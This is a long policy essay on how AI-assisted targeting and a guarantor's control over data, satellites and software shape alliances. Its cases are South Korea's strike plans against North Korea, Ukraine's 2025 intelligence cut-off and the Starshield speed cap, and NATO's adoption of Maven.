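South Korea's experience is the most relevant to AI. In 2017 it let the United States finish deploying THAAD, which intercepts missiles as they descend. China objected that the system's radar could help defend the American homeland against Chinese missiles, and punished South Korea with unofficial economic sanctions. A network built to find launchers would need many more sensors than THAAD, and its purpose would be openly offensive. An ally that hosted part of it could expect at least as much anger from China.

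Watts compares only a handful of cases, in which the threat, the consultation and the sharing of technology all varied together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences also stopped Sentinel and its successors before much was built, and the allies of the 1960s were reacting mainly to a plan. Still, the record counts against the simple claim that whatever makes the guarantor safer will reassure its allies. Allies were most content when the system also protected them and when Washington had consulted them.

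Counterforce could do better than Sentinel in that respect, since destroying a launcher protects whichever country its missile was aimed at. How well it protects an ally depends largely on which launchers are hit first. An American commander with too few weapons for every launcher would be under heavy pressure to start with the long-range missiles that can reach the United States, while a South Korean officer would want to start with those aimed at Seoul.

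## An ally with its own AI-assisted strike forces: South Korea

South Korea is building forces that would let it make that choice for itself. It has no nuclear weapons, but it has acquired many precise missiles, along with stealth aircraft, surveillance satellites and interceptors, and it plans to use them against North Korea's nuclear arsenal. According to Bowers and Hiim's *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), few if any other non-nuclear states have tried to deter a nuclear-armed enemy this way. These forces could protect South Korea if the United States stayed out of a war, but using them could also start a nuclear war that the United States would find very hard to avoid joining.

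### Three plans against North Korea's missiles

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense announced Kill Chain and Korean Air and Missile Defense in 2012, and added Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation in 2016, after North Korea's fifth nuclear test. Under Kill Chain, South Korea would destroy the North's missiles and launchers as soon as it judged an attack imminent. Korean Air and Missile Defense would intercept the missiles that survived. Under the third plan, South Korea would respond to a North Korean attack with a large salvo against the North's leaders and military headquarters. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in, who was negotiating with the North at the time, gave the two offensive plans a blander joint name, the Strategic Strike System. His government planned to spend $27.9 billion on these capabilities from 2020 to 2024, almost four times the figure in the plan for 2016 to 2020.

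Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, describes what the military wants from AI in each plan. For Kill Chain, it wants software to identify and track launchers and help strike many of them at once, partly with drones and robots, so that it can decide to strike faster and make fewer errors.

South Korea has very little time to destroy a North Korean missile before it is launched. The original plan allowed 30 minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher. By 2018, according to an American general whom Bowers and Hiim cite, North Korea could fire a missile in about 12 minutes. A ballistic missile takes about six minutes to hit a target 500 kilometres away, so against a launcher at that distance South Korea would have about six minutes for everything else. If analysts used five of those minutes, the president would have only one to decide, but software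 that did their work in one minute would leave the president five. Military AI could therefore lengthen the time for human judgment in this case, although critics often warn that it shortens it. The extra minutes would disappear if North Korea learned to launch faster, or if South Korean commanders used them to attack more targets.

The number of targets is a bigger problem. South Korean lawmakers have said the North has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles, most of them able to carry nuclear warheads. South Korea could not tell which missiles were carrying them, so it would probably have to attack them all. The North also has thousands of hardened underground shelters. In August 2024 its state media announced the delivery of 250 new short-range launchers to units near the border, which would more than double the lawmakers' figure for launchers if all of them work and have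 missiles.

Against this, one South Korean news report said that the planned missile force could destroy 70 per cent of the North's missiles and long-range artillery within 24 hours. Destroying 70 per cent of 200 launchers would leave 60, and 24 hours is 120 times as long as the North needs to fire. Bowers and Hiim also estimated that the air force could launch about 86 cruise missiles in a first strike, since about 43 of its 59 suitable F-15K aircraft would be ready at any time and each could carry two missiles. South Korea has since had time to buy more, but better software can only improve the choice of targets, not increase the number of missiles.

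Missile defence suits computers better. Choi lists software that predicts an incoming missile's path, combines data from several sensors, filters out false alarms and assigns interceptors. A short-range missile can arrive less than six minutes after launch, too soon for people to do these tasks well by hand. But the defender can still run out of interceptors. Each battery of South Korea's Cheongung Block 2 system can reportedly launch 24 interceptors. If commanders fire two at every incoming missile, the battery can engage only 12, and the North could fire more. Software that reliably recognized decoys would save some interceptors. In 2018 the defence ministry said it could protect only strategic targets in Seoul and important airbases.

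AI would keep target lists up to date, assess damage and advise commanders, to make South Korea's retaliation fast and certain. Certainty probably matters more than speed. Retaliation depends on South Korean commanders and launchers surviving a North Korean attack. A government that retaliates within minutes has less time to find out what has happened.

Most of this is still in development. The army already uses AI to analyse surveillance footage on part of the border with the North, and the defence ministry wants an "AI staff officer" by 2028. In 2026 the ministry and the arms procurement agency allocated 142.7 billion won (roughly $100 million) to AI for command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving. That was four times the previous year's figure but only about 2.4 per cent of the military research budget. Choi reports that analysts blame slow progress on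 a staff shortage and on responsibilities scattered among the ministry, the procurement agency, the armed services and research institutes. In January 2026 the ministry created an AI bureau and a deputy minister's post to oversee it.

### Who would command in a war

In a war, an American four-star general would command the combined American and South Korean forces. South Korea wants one of its own generals in that post, a change that officials call the transfer of wartime operational control. It also wants that general to have better software. The allies have shared a command network since 2015, and in December 2025 the arms company Hanwha Systems won a contract worth 93.7 billion won to upgrade it. The new version will analyse the situation with AI and give commanders automated decision support. The military hopes to have it working by 2029.

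According to Choi, South Korea is aiming for the transfer in 2028. If both dates are met, a Korean general would take command about a year before the new system is ready. But the United States has not agreed to any year for the transfer.

The allies are assessing the future command in three stages. South Korea's national security adviser says they completed the second-stage assessment during their August exercise (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*). South Korea's defence minister had told lawmakers that he wanted to finish verifying that stage and settle on a target year by the end of 2026. The United States has reservations about going faster, according to *S. Korea, US agree to hold key defense talks after midterm elections* (The Korea Times, 2026). The ministers' annual meeting, where they might have settled the matter, has moved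 from October to early 2027. The Pentagon blames scheduling conflicts, and the two ministers have agreed to meet in Washington in December (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*).

On 16 August, hours before that month's exercise was due to begin, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to reduce joint exercises substantially. In his post, quoted in *Trump Orders Hegseth To 'Substantially Reduce' Joint Military Exercises With South Korea* (DeCamp, 2026), he cited his good relationship with Kim Jong Un and called the exercises costly and "totally inappropriate and hostile". He also mentioned South Korea's refusal to take part in actions against Iran, according to *Trump instructs Pentagon to reduce military exercises with South Korea* (AsiaOne, 2026). Three days later, *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills* (Lee and Kim, 2026)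 reported that the allies would end the exercise early and scale back its field training.

In Snyder's terms, South Korea had avoided entrapment in the Middle East, and the United States responded with a minor act of abandonment. The practical damage may go beyond a few lost days, because the allies need these exercises to test the future command, and officers need them to learn when a new decision-support system is wrong.

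After a transfer, both presidents would still direct the joint command, so Seoul would not have sole control of a war. The transfer would affect the danger of entrapment mainly through its conditions, because meeting them also makes South Korea more able to act without the alliance. Before it hands over command, the United States wants South Korea to improve its missile defences, surveillance and command systems. Bowers and Hiim point out that South Korea needs the same improvements to attack North Korea's missiles by itself.

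### Conventional weapons in a nuclear plan

The United States has tried to bring these forces into its own nuclear planning. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that South Korea might acquire nuclear weapons if the North's arsenal kept growing. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, think he was using the threat to win concessions. In April, he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which created the Nuclear Consultative Group. The group first met that July.

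One of the group's main tasks is conventional-nuclear integration, which is joint planning for South Korean conventional forces to support American nuclear operations. NATO has long had a similar arrangement, in which allied aircraft without nuclear weapons train to support those that carry them, for example by attacking air defences along the route. South Korea could contribute surveillance, precise missiles and air defence, according to *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* (Sohn, 2026). The two governments adopted joint guidelines in 2024.

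The group last met in Seoul on 11 June 2026. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) reports that officials reviewed integration, exercises and how the allies would consult in a nuclear crisis, and signed guidelines for protecting the information they share. The United States reaffirmed that it would defend South Korea with its full range of capabilities, including nuclear ones. The National Defense Strategy had not reaffirmed this five months earlier. The statement also restored the goal of denuclearizing North Korea, which ABC Color's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026) noted was missing from the previous year's statement. The next meeting is scheduled for 7 and 8 December in Washington, according to the Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on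 N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026). It comes a week after Kim made a state visit to Beijing, where neither he nor President Xi Jinping mentioned denuclearization in the public account of their talks.

Hanbyeol Sohn, a professor at Korea National Defense University, thinks consultation is not enough. South Korea helps shape the broad strategy, but the United States alone still decides when it would use nuclear weapons, what they would hit, and in what order. When South Koreans become anxious, the United States sends a bomber or a submarine, treating their anxiety as a problem of communication. Drawing on a distinction made by Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, Sohn says American officials ask whether their forces are sufficient to deter North Korea, while South Koreans also ask whether the arrangement satisfies them. Sohn expects a dissatisfied ally to become more interested in its own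 bomb, even if those forces are sufficient.

Sohn wants South Korea and the United States to manage deterrence together. They would regularly assess their deterrence posture, plan operations and weapons jointly, and keep standing procedures for consulting in a crisis. They would also hold exercises with Japan and NATO. He argues that the United States needs this too, because it may have to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time and can use South Korea's missiles and arms factories.

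Sohn is persuasive about what each side could offer, but less persuasive about why Washington would give up control. He writes that the United States wants "controllable allied autonomy" while South Korea wants a real part in decisions. He does not think bargaining can resolve this difference, and says it will end only when the allies manage deterrence together. That makes joint management both the goal and the means of reaching it. Bargaining may be more realistic, because Yoon obtained the Nuclear Consultative Group by talking about a South Korean bomb, and South Korea's conventional missiles give it something else to bargain with.

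The American preference for keeping nuclear roles in American hands showed again in July 2026, when Vipin Narang, who had helped negotiate the 2024 guidelines, spoke at a symposium held by South Korea's Strategic Command. He opposed both returning land-based nuclear weapons to South Korea and adopting an arrangement like NATO's, in which allied aircraft would deliver American bombs. He said such weapons might not be fully usable in a war and could draw resources away from conventional missions. He preferred nuclear cruise missiles on American submarines. Sohn and Lee (2026), in *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, infer that he wanted only Americans to fire American nuclear weapons in Asia. Narang no longer speaks for the government, and Sohn and Lee are critics of his, but the preference they attribute to him matches current practice.

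Sohn and Lee object that the debate treats three decisions as one: which American weapons to assign to Korea, where to keep them, and who should deliver them. The allies could assign a submarine's missiles to Korea, for example, without basing any weapons there. Sohn and Lee worry most about a North Korean attack with a small nuclear weapon, and they cite the Atlantic Council's Guardian Tiger tabletop exercises as evidence of this danger. They think neither ally can fully counter this threat alone.

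The United States limits the number of governments that can fire its nuclear weapons by keeping nuclear roles to itself, but South Korea can still fire conventional missiles at North Korea's nuclear weapons.

### A hedge against abandonment

The United States already has far better strike forces, but Bowers and Hiim explain South Korea's as a hedge against relying on its ally. In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled an island, and American efforts to restrain the response led South Korea to think the United States might hold it back in a crisis. North Korea then came close to being able to hit the continental United States with nuclear weapons. This raised a Korean version of de Gaulle's old question, whether the United States would give up a West Coast city for Seoul.

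In the short term, the missiles would give South Korea some deterrent if the Americans left. Nobody doubts that South Korea would fight for its own survival, whereas a guarantor might not fight for an ally. South Korea's forces might not work, but even unreliable forces can deter, as Healey's 5 per cent suggests. If Kim expects to lose his regime and his life should an attack fail, even a small chance that South Korea could defeat it may be enough to deter him. The North would also gain less from driving the allies apart, because South Korea would not be left helpless.

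In the longer term, the missiles would make it easier for South Korea to build a nuclear force. Several types could probably carry nuclear warheads, and the missiles might deter the North from attacking in the period between an American departure and the first usable South Korean bomb. Bowers and Hiim admit that it is hard to prove this motive has influenced the government.

The hedge has an uncertain effect on how much reassurance South Korea needs. In the simple model, an ally demands more credibility when K, the cost of arming itself with nuclear weapons, falls. If South Korea's missiles make a nuclear programme safer and halve K from 20 to 10, while L, its loss if abandoned, stays at 100, the credibility it demands rises from 80 to 90 per cent. But the missiles also make abandonment less disastrous. If they halve L to 50 as well, the figure returns to 80 per cent. A better-armed South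 Korea is therefore harder to reassure only if its missiles reduce K by a larger proportion than L.

### How an ally's strike could draw in the guarantor

Choi warns that North Korea may use nuclear weapons early if it thinks AI-assisted forces could destroy its arsenal and it also has less time to decide. This danger could arise even if the North only suspects that South Korean software can find its launchers. South Korea has good reason to encourage that suspicion, because its plan won't deter the North unless the North believes it could work.

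South Korea has said that it would strike only if an attack was imminent, but to be reassured by this, the North has to trust the South to recognize an imminent attack correctly. Suppose a crisis lasts 30 days, and on each day when the North is not preparing to attack, there is a 1 per cent chance that South Korea's software indicates that it is. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If 5 such crises in 100 would lead to a real attack, about 25 of the other 95 would produce a false alarm. A president who struck at every alarm would start about five wars for each attack forestalled. Officers would look for confirmation first, but with 12 minutes before a launch, they would have little time to find it.

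North Korea can prepare for such a strike by letting more people launch nuclear weapons. Bowers and Hiim warned that the North might allow commanders to fire if they lost contact with Pyongyang, which would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. In September 2022 the North adopted a law under which its nuclear forces must strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command system. Nobody outside the country knows whether it has set up a way to do this, but the law shows that the government worries about the problem.

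North Korea could also fire first. Bowers and Hiim acknowledge that this looks suicidal, given what the United States would probably do in return, but they argue that a leader who expects to lose his weapons and his regime within the hour has little reason for restraint. He might use short-range nuclear missiles against South Korean airbases and launchers while holding back the long-range ones, hoping that the threat to American cities would keep the United States out.

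An American president would then face the old choice between retaliating, which would risk an American city, and staying out, which would show every other ally that the guarantee was unreliable. Many of the American troops in South Korea might already be dead. If the war had begun with a South Korean strike on a false alarm, the United States would have had no part in the decision that started it. South Korea's conventional weapons could entrap the United States in this way even if the United States kept control of the nuclear ones.

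South Korea would also find it hard to keep such a war small. A strike on hundreds of launchers, headquarters and communications sites would look much like the start of an invasion, whatever Seoul said about its aims. The plan to kill the North's leaders makes this worse, because leaders who expect to die anyway gain nothing by stopping. They may even avoid negotiating, for fear that a phone call would reveal where they are.

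North Korea's actions could also start an escalation. Choi notes that AI-assisted weapons depend on networks, and that an attack on one important hub might paralyse a whole command system. North Korea might intend a limited electronic attack that South Korea or the United States mistook for the start of a general one. Drones could add to the danger, because cheap ones able to find their own way to a radar would threaten the equipment South Korea's plans depend on. In March 2025 KCNA, North Korea's state news agency, reported that Kim had watched tests of attack drones with AI and wanted unmanned systems and AI to have top priority in modernizing the armed forces, though the report is better evidence of ambition than of ability.

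Choi recommends that the allies agree on shared safeguards for using military AI in their combined command, and that they try to keep some means of communicating with Pyongyang. She does not call for South Korea to give up the technology. The most reassuring use of AI would be on the border, where more accurate monitoring could prevent false alerts and, if there were an agreement, show whether both sides were keeping to it.

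### Are conventional threats safer than nuclear ones?

Seitz and Sukin are more favourable to such strikes. They want the United States and its Asian allies to deter nuclear attacks mainly with conventional counterforce, which would threaten enemy weapons without crossing the nuclear threshold. They would keep the nuclear guarantee, with American nuclear weapons as a last resort.

They argue that this would suit allies better. Governments in Asia fear both that the United States will abandon them and that it will start a nuclear war around them. President Eisenhower remarked in the 1950s that South Korea and Taiwan did not want to be defended by nuclear weapons. South Korea has no control over American nuclear weapons, but it owns many of the conventional weapons and would have a strong claim to help plan their use. If the United States relied less on nuclear threats, allies might be less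 inclined to think they needed nuclear weapons of their own.

Seitz and Sukin also expect China to find conventional weapons less alarming. Conventional missiles cannot destroy its whole arsenal, since many of its nuclear missiles are in silos and the mobile ones are exposed mainly while they are in their garrisons. Better tracking software would make the mobile missiles easier to hit elsewhere, but it would not make the silos more vulnerable. But in 2010 an officer in China's missile force complained that a new South Korean cruise missile had a longer range than deterring North Korea required and could reach many parts of China. Seitz and Sukin want to separate conventional threats from nuclear ones, while South Korea and the United States are tying them together through conventional-nuclear integration. This makes the officer's worry more reasonable, because South Korean missiles might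 then clear the way for American nuclear ones.

Their argument is weakest for North Korea, as they partly concede. They cite Bowers and Hiim on how precise conventional weapons pressure a state with a small arsenal to fire it before losing it, but reply that the North has mostly worried about American nuclear weapons and will probably enlarge its arsenal whatever its enemies do. But a conventional strike is easier to order than a nuclear one, which makes the threat more believable and gives the North more reason to fear an attack.

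Seitz and Sukin also draw on war games that Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham described in 2024. Teams played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times, with nuclear weapons available to both sides. Seitz and Sukin conclude from the results that more American nuclear weapons would probably add little to deterrence against China, while more conventional forces would help. But the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese invasion was failing, so conventional strength may help prevent a war but make it more dangerous if one starts. The games are limited evidence for Korea because players do not face real losses, and because nuclear-armed North Korea is much the weaker side and could be fighting for its survival from the first hour.

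Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Seitz and Sukin find conventional counterforce safer than heavier reliance on nuclear threats, while Bowers and Hiim ask what South Korea's forces add when the United States already threatens the North. Both could be right. Whether South Korea's own forces make it safer depends largely on how often North Korea would fire because it feared a disarming strike. Suppose that without these forces the North would deliberately use a nuclear weapon in 5 crises out of 100. With them, it would do so in only 3, but in another 10 it would come to believe that a disarming strike was on its way. If it fired in a quarter of those 10, the total would be 5.5, slightly worse than without the forces. If it fired in a tenth, the total would be 4, and South Korea would be safer. The break-even rate is one in five, but nobody knows the true rate.

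Roberts told Bowers and Hiim that when Washington accepted South Korea's plans for counterforce, it insisted on keeping control of surveillance because officials feared entrapment. Without American satellites and aircraft to find the launchers, South Korea could not easily have attacked them alone. South Korea's first long-range Global Hawk drones entered service in 2019, and it planned to deploy four radar satellites from 2023. It needs American images less as it collects more of its own and trains software to analyze them.

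## When the guarantor controls the data and the software

As long as South Korea needs American surveillance to find North Korea's launchers, the United States can hold back a South Korean strike it opposes by withholding the data. It could abandon an ally the same way, without withdrawing any troops. An army can't stockpile next week's satellite images before a war as it can shells and spare parts. AI makes armies more dependent on supplies they can't stockpile, because targeting software needs fresh data every day and updates every few months.

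### What an ally borrows

An AI-assisted force needs data from sensors such as satellites, radar aircraft and listening stations. Most allies own few satellites and rely on the guarantor for images and for warnings of attack. The guarantor can stop both within hours. The ally will notice if everything stops, but it may take much longer to notice that the guarantor is leaving out some images or warnings, or sending them late. Communications satellites carry video and commands between drones and their pilots. The company that runs these satellites can slow or block the connection in minutes, by its own choice or on a government's orders.

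Software learns to recognize targets from labelled data, which are images or recordings where people have marked what each object is. If the guarantor stops supplying this data, an ally keeps what it already has, so the software works almost as well at first. Over the following months, the enemy brings in new vehicles and camouflage, and the software makes more mistakes. A small country without nuclear weapons can also supply data to a nuclear power. Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026).

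If the ally has a copy of the trained software, called a model, on its own computers, the supplier can withhold new versions but cannot easily take back the old one. If the ally sends its questions to the supplier's computers, the supplier can refuse them at once. It can also change how the model behaves, which the ally might discover only after weeks of testing.

Many armed forces rent computing power from American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft acted on its own review, without an order from the US government. American authorities may also be able to read what allies store. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told The Nerve that US law lets them obtain data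 anywhere in the world if an American company holds it.

The targeting platform, such as Maven, brings all this together on one screen. A platform on the ally's own servers would keep running after a quarrel with the guarantor, but without updates it would gradually develop security holes and fail to connect to new equipment. Britain has had a similar arrangement for decades. It can fire its Trident nuclear missiles without American permission, but it draws them from a stock it shares with the US Navy and could not maintain them alone for long.

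| What the ally borrows | Who can cut it off | How soon a cut does harm | Would the ally notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and warnings | The guarantor's government | Hours | Yes, unless the guarantor only thins or delays them |
| Satellite connections | The operator or its government | Minutes | Yes, but perhaps not who did it |
| Labelled data | Whoever collects it | Months | Yes |
| A model on the supplier's computers | The supplier or its government | Minutes | Yes if it stops, perhaps not if it changes |
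| A model on the ally's computers | The supplier, by withholding updates | Months | Yes |
| Rented computing | The company or its government | Hours or days | Yes |
| A platform on the ally's servers | The supplier, by withholding updates and repairs | Months | Yes |

A guarantor can use export law to control weapons that it neither built nor supplied. When Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow cruise missiles, Ukraine could not at first fire them into Russia. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the software and data for planning the missiles' routes fell under American arms export rules, so Ukraine needed Washington's approval.

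### The intelligence suspension of March 2025

Ukraine is the best-documented case, although the United States has never promised to fight for it. In early March 2025, days after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky, Washington suspended weapons shipments and intelligence sharing. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the intelligence cut to 3 March, while The Kyiv Independent's *US intelligence sharing pause affects Russian aerial strikes warnings, NYT reports* dates it to 5 March. The intelligence cut ended on 11 March, after six or eight days.

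The flow of data may have shrunk before it stopped, which would explain the two dates. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Daily Herald said that target coordinates for HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had stopped arriving "in recent weeks". Another officer, serving in Russia's Kursk region, had received no American coordinates for long-range drone strikes since 3 March. Maxar, an American satellite company, also blocked Ukrainian users from images that the US government had bought for them.

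The intelligence cut harmed Ukraine sooner than the weapons cut. Experts thought Ukraine could manage without new American weapons for at least a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence*, but without the intelligence, Ukraine immediately found it harder to locate and track Russian troops, tanks and ships. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, cited an officer who said Ukraine could no longer use some of its best weapons. It also cited a government source who said that Ukraine could no longer detect approaching Russian aircraft and that its operations in Kursk had suffered most.

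Ukraine had held part of Kursk since August 2024, hoping to trade it in peace talks, but lost much of it during the suspension. Soldiers there called the lack of American intelligence "especially problematic", according to Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’* (2025). Kasapoğlu wrote more cautiously in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* that the halt "appears to have impeded" Ukraine's forces. The caution is sensible, because Russia had been gathering troops in Kursk for months and its drones were already attacking the main Ukrainian supply road. That same week, Russian soldiers crept through a disused gas pipeline and came out behind the Ukrainian lines. Ukraine might have lost the ground even without the suspension, though probably more slowly.

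Several soldiers and commanders told The Kyiv Independent that the cut had little or no effect on them. One artilleryman in Kursk said he got his intelligence from his drones. This is compatible with the other reports, because soldiers at the front were the least likely to miss the satellites. A small drone can find a tank five kilometres away, but not an ammunition depot 70 kilometres away or a bomber taking off deep inside Russia.

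The suspension was meant to pressure Ukraine, and it seems to have worked. The United States resumed both weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing on the day Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

### A speed limit that nobody admits ordering

Ukrainian forces use Starshield, the military version of Elon Musk's SpaceX satellite internet service Starlink, to fly many of their drones. *Ukraine’s Starshield access is still crippled* (Rushton, 2026) reports that from about 12 October 2026, connections failed whenever a terminal moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour, and often at lower speeds. Drones stopped in mid-flight and fell, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. The speed cap was worst for the interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones, some of which can fly at 600 kilometres an hour.

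Trump was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for the price of diesel. Ukraine does not use Starshield for those attacks, so the cap did not directly prevent them. The cap may have been a punishment, but nobody has proved that.

No one in Washington has accepted responsibility for the cap either. In ABC News' *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support* (2026), a Ukrainian source said that SpaceX gave no warning and did not answer questions. Musk replied that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who traced the order to the White House. The Telegraph's sources, whom Rushton also cites, said that Musk proposed the cap and Trump agreed. The Wall Street Journal reported that on 21 October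 Trump told Musk to lift it. Two days later, Ukrainian officials said it was still in place.

Kyiv got full speed back at about that time, but the cap returned nearly three weeks later, Zoria (2026) reported on 12 November in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*. Katola (2026) reports in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* that a Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, while SpaceX insisted nothing had changed. The cap was still unexplained in early December. According to Vivdych (2026) in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue, Musk said he had restricted only the civilian Starlink, and NATO could not tell who was responsible.

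Livingstone (2026), in *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, reported that Ukrainian officials also believed in October that the United States had stopped sharing some important intelligence. Trump said that sharing continued as usual. A source in Kyiv told ABC News that warnings of Russian attacks arrived one night, but late. Officials in Kyiv would find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary fault.

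A partner can escape this pressure by building drones that need no connection. Ukraine already uses software to steer some drones over the last stretch of an attack, and every failed connection gives it another reason to let the software do more. A guarantor that uses a satellite network as leverage may therefore encourage its partner to field more autonomous weapons, which the guarantor cannot restrain by limiting access to the network.

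### Is it cheaper than withdrawing troops?

Cutting off data is easier for the guarantor than withdrawing troops. The Pentagon has spent months reviewing American forces in Europe, and Congress has limited how far it can reduce them. Moving a brigade takes ships, aircraft and a place to house the soldiers. The intelligence suspension required only an order, and it ended in less time than a brigade would need to prepare to move.

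A cut is also easier to reverse, but only for the guarantor. The United States could restore the data, but doing so did not return Ukraine's lost ground in Kursk or bring back people who had died because a warning came late. Service can also take time to resume after the guarantor orders it restored, as the October cap showed.

Even a short cut-off can be dangerous, because an enemy can time its attack to coincide with it. An ally cut off for ten days each year would be without data on fewer than 3 per cent of days, but the chance of an attack falling on one of those days could be higher than that. The suspension in March 2025 was public, so Russia could plan around it. A guarantor is also most likely to cut off an ally when the two are quarrelling over how to handle a crisis, and an attack is most likely then too.

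Because a guarantor loses little by cutting off data, it may do so more often, and each cut will then be weaker evidence of whether it would fight for the ally. Suppose an ally puts c, the credibility of the guarantee, at 50 per cent. It thinks that a guarantor that would fight cuts off data in 20 per cent of serious quarrels, and that one that would not fight does so in 40 per cent. After one cut, c falls to 33 per cent. If the ally thinks the same two kinds of guarantor would withdraw their troops in 1 per cent and 20 per cent of quarrels, a withdrawal lowers c from 50 to about 5 per cent. A single data cut therefore damages credibility much less than a withdrawal, but if the ally treats each cut as separate evidence, three cuts bring c down to 11 per cent.

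Ukraine has been through three such episodes since March 2025, if the November cap was deliberate. NATO members have better reason to expect American help than Ukraine did, so they should not apply its experience to themselves unchanged. But they have paid attention to it. The Belfer Center at Harvard wrote that the 2025 pause "sent shockwaves through the national security and foreign policy communities".

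### Help from China, Russia and France

Other great powers also provide intelligence. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. That July, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, deputy chief of India's army, said China had given Pakistan "live inputs" about Indian forces. He said that during talks between the two armies, the Pakistanis knew a particular Indian unit was ready to strike and asked India to pull it back. Singh offered no evidence, and Pakistan denied the account. His account is plausible because Pakistan buys most of its weapons from China and used Chinese fighters and missiles in the fighting, but India also had reason to attribute its aircraft losses to a stronger opponent.

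China is not Pakistan's guarantor, and Pakistan has nuclear weapons of its own. If Singh was right, China gave its partner valuable help without sending forces or making any promise. Secrecy made the help easier for Beijing to give, but it also meant the help could not deter India beforehand. There is no public record of China cutting Pakistan off during a crisis.

In March 2026 American officials told the Washington Post that Russia was giving Iran the positions of American warships and aircraft. Russia did not fight for Iran, which suggests that sharing intelligence can substitute for fighting as well as lead to it. An ally should therefore be careful about treating a good supply of data as a sign that troops will follow.

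France matters more to Europe because it is a nuclear power and has offered to do more for its neighbours. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, which a year earlier had come mostly from the United States. Nobody outside the two governments can check that fraction, and it doesn't measure how useful the intelligence is, since a warning of a missile launch is more useful than old photographs. In October two European officials admitted to ABC News that an American withdrawal would still leave a gap in Ukraine's surveillance and reconnaissance.

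### NATO and the Maven Smart System

NATO bought Maven in the same month that Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The purchase took less than six months from the decision that NATO needed such a system, according to The EurAsian Times' *NATO Acquires “NATO MSS”, An AI-Enabled Warfighting System*, which is very quick for military software. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's modernization, has said that Europe has no viable alternative, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. In June 2026 NATO declared the system ready for regular use throughout its command structure, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). By July it was reportedly using Maven to track Russian forces.

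After the Starshield cap, Europeans asked whether someone in the United States could switch Maven off as well. Louis Mosley, a senior executive at Palantir, said neither the company nor the American government could, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026). His assurance may well be true of the program itself, but it does not cover later updates or the American satellite images without which Maven's map of Russia would show much less.

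European governments have drawn different conclusions. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for Maven in late November, ten days after Russian missiles landed on its territory. France and Germany have stayed out of Maven. *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration in July promising a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. They named Arcadia, a French system still in development, as the starting point.

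France expects a version of Arcadia that troops can use by the middle of 2027. Germany also wants a system next year and has left Palantir off its shortlist. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* cites a person familiar with Germany's plans, who told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir but could meet about 80 per cent of the country's needs within a year. The Netherlands already uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years. Its arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said Europe had plenty of knowledge about military AI but that it was "very fragmented". *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. Karp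 has a commercial interest in the matter, but NATO's own commanders agree with him about how far Europe is behind.

Britain has gone further with Palantir than most. The defence ministry signed a partnership with the company in September 2025 to speed up planning and targeting with tools that Ukraine had already tested, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. It has since awarded Palantir a £240 million contract, which revived worries about "lock-in", according to Barker's *Palantir's growing influence on the British state*. An army is locked in when moving its data and retraining its staff would be a greater burden than keeping a supplier it has come to distrust.

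Cole and Wilkinson report fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch". They still expect Britain to keep relying on American technology, and in September Britain signed another partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Those measures would help Britain find faulty software but would not stop a foreign government from withdrawing software that worked.

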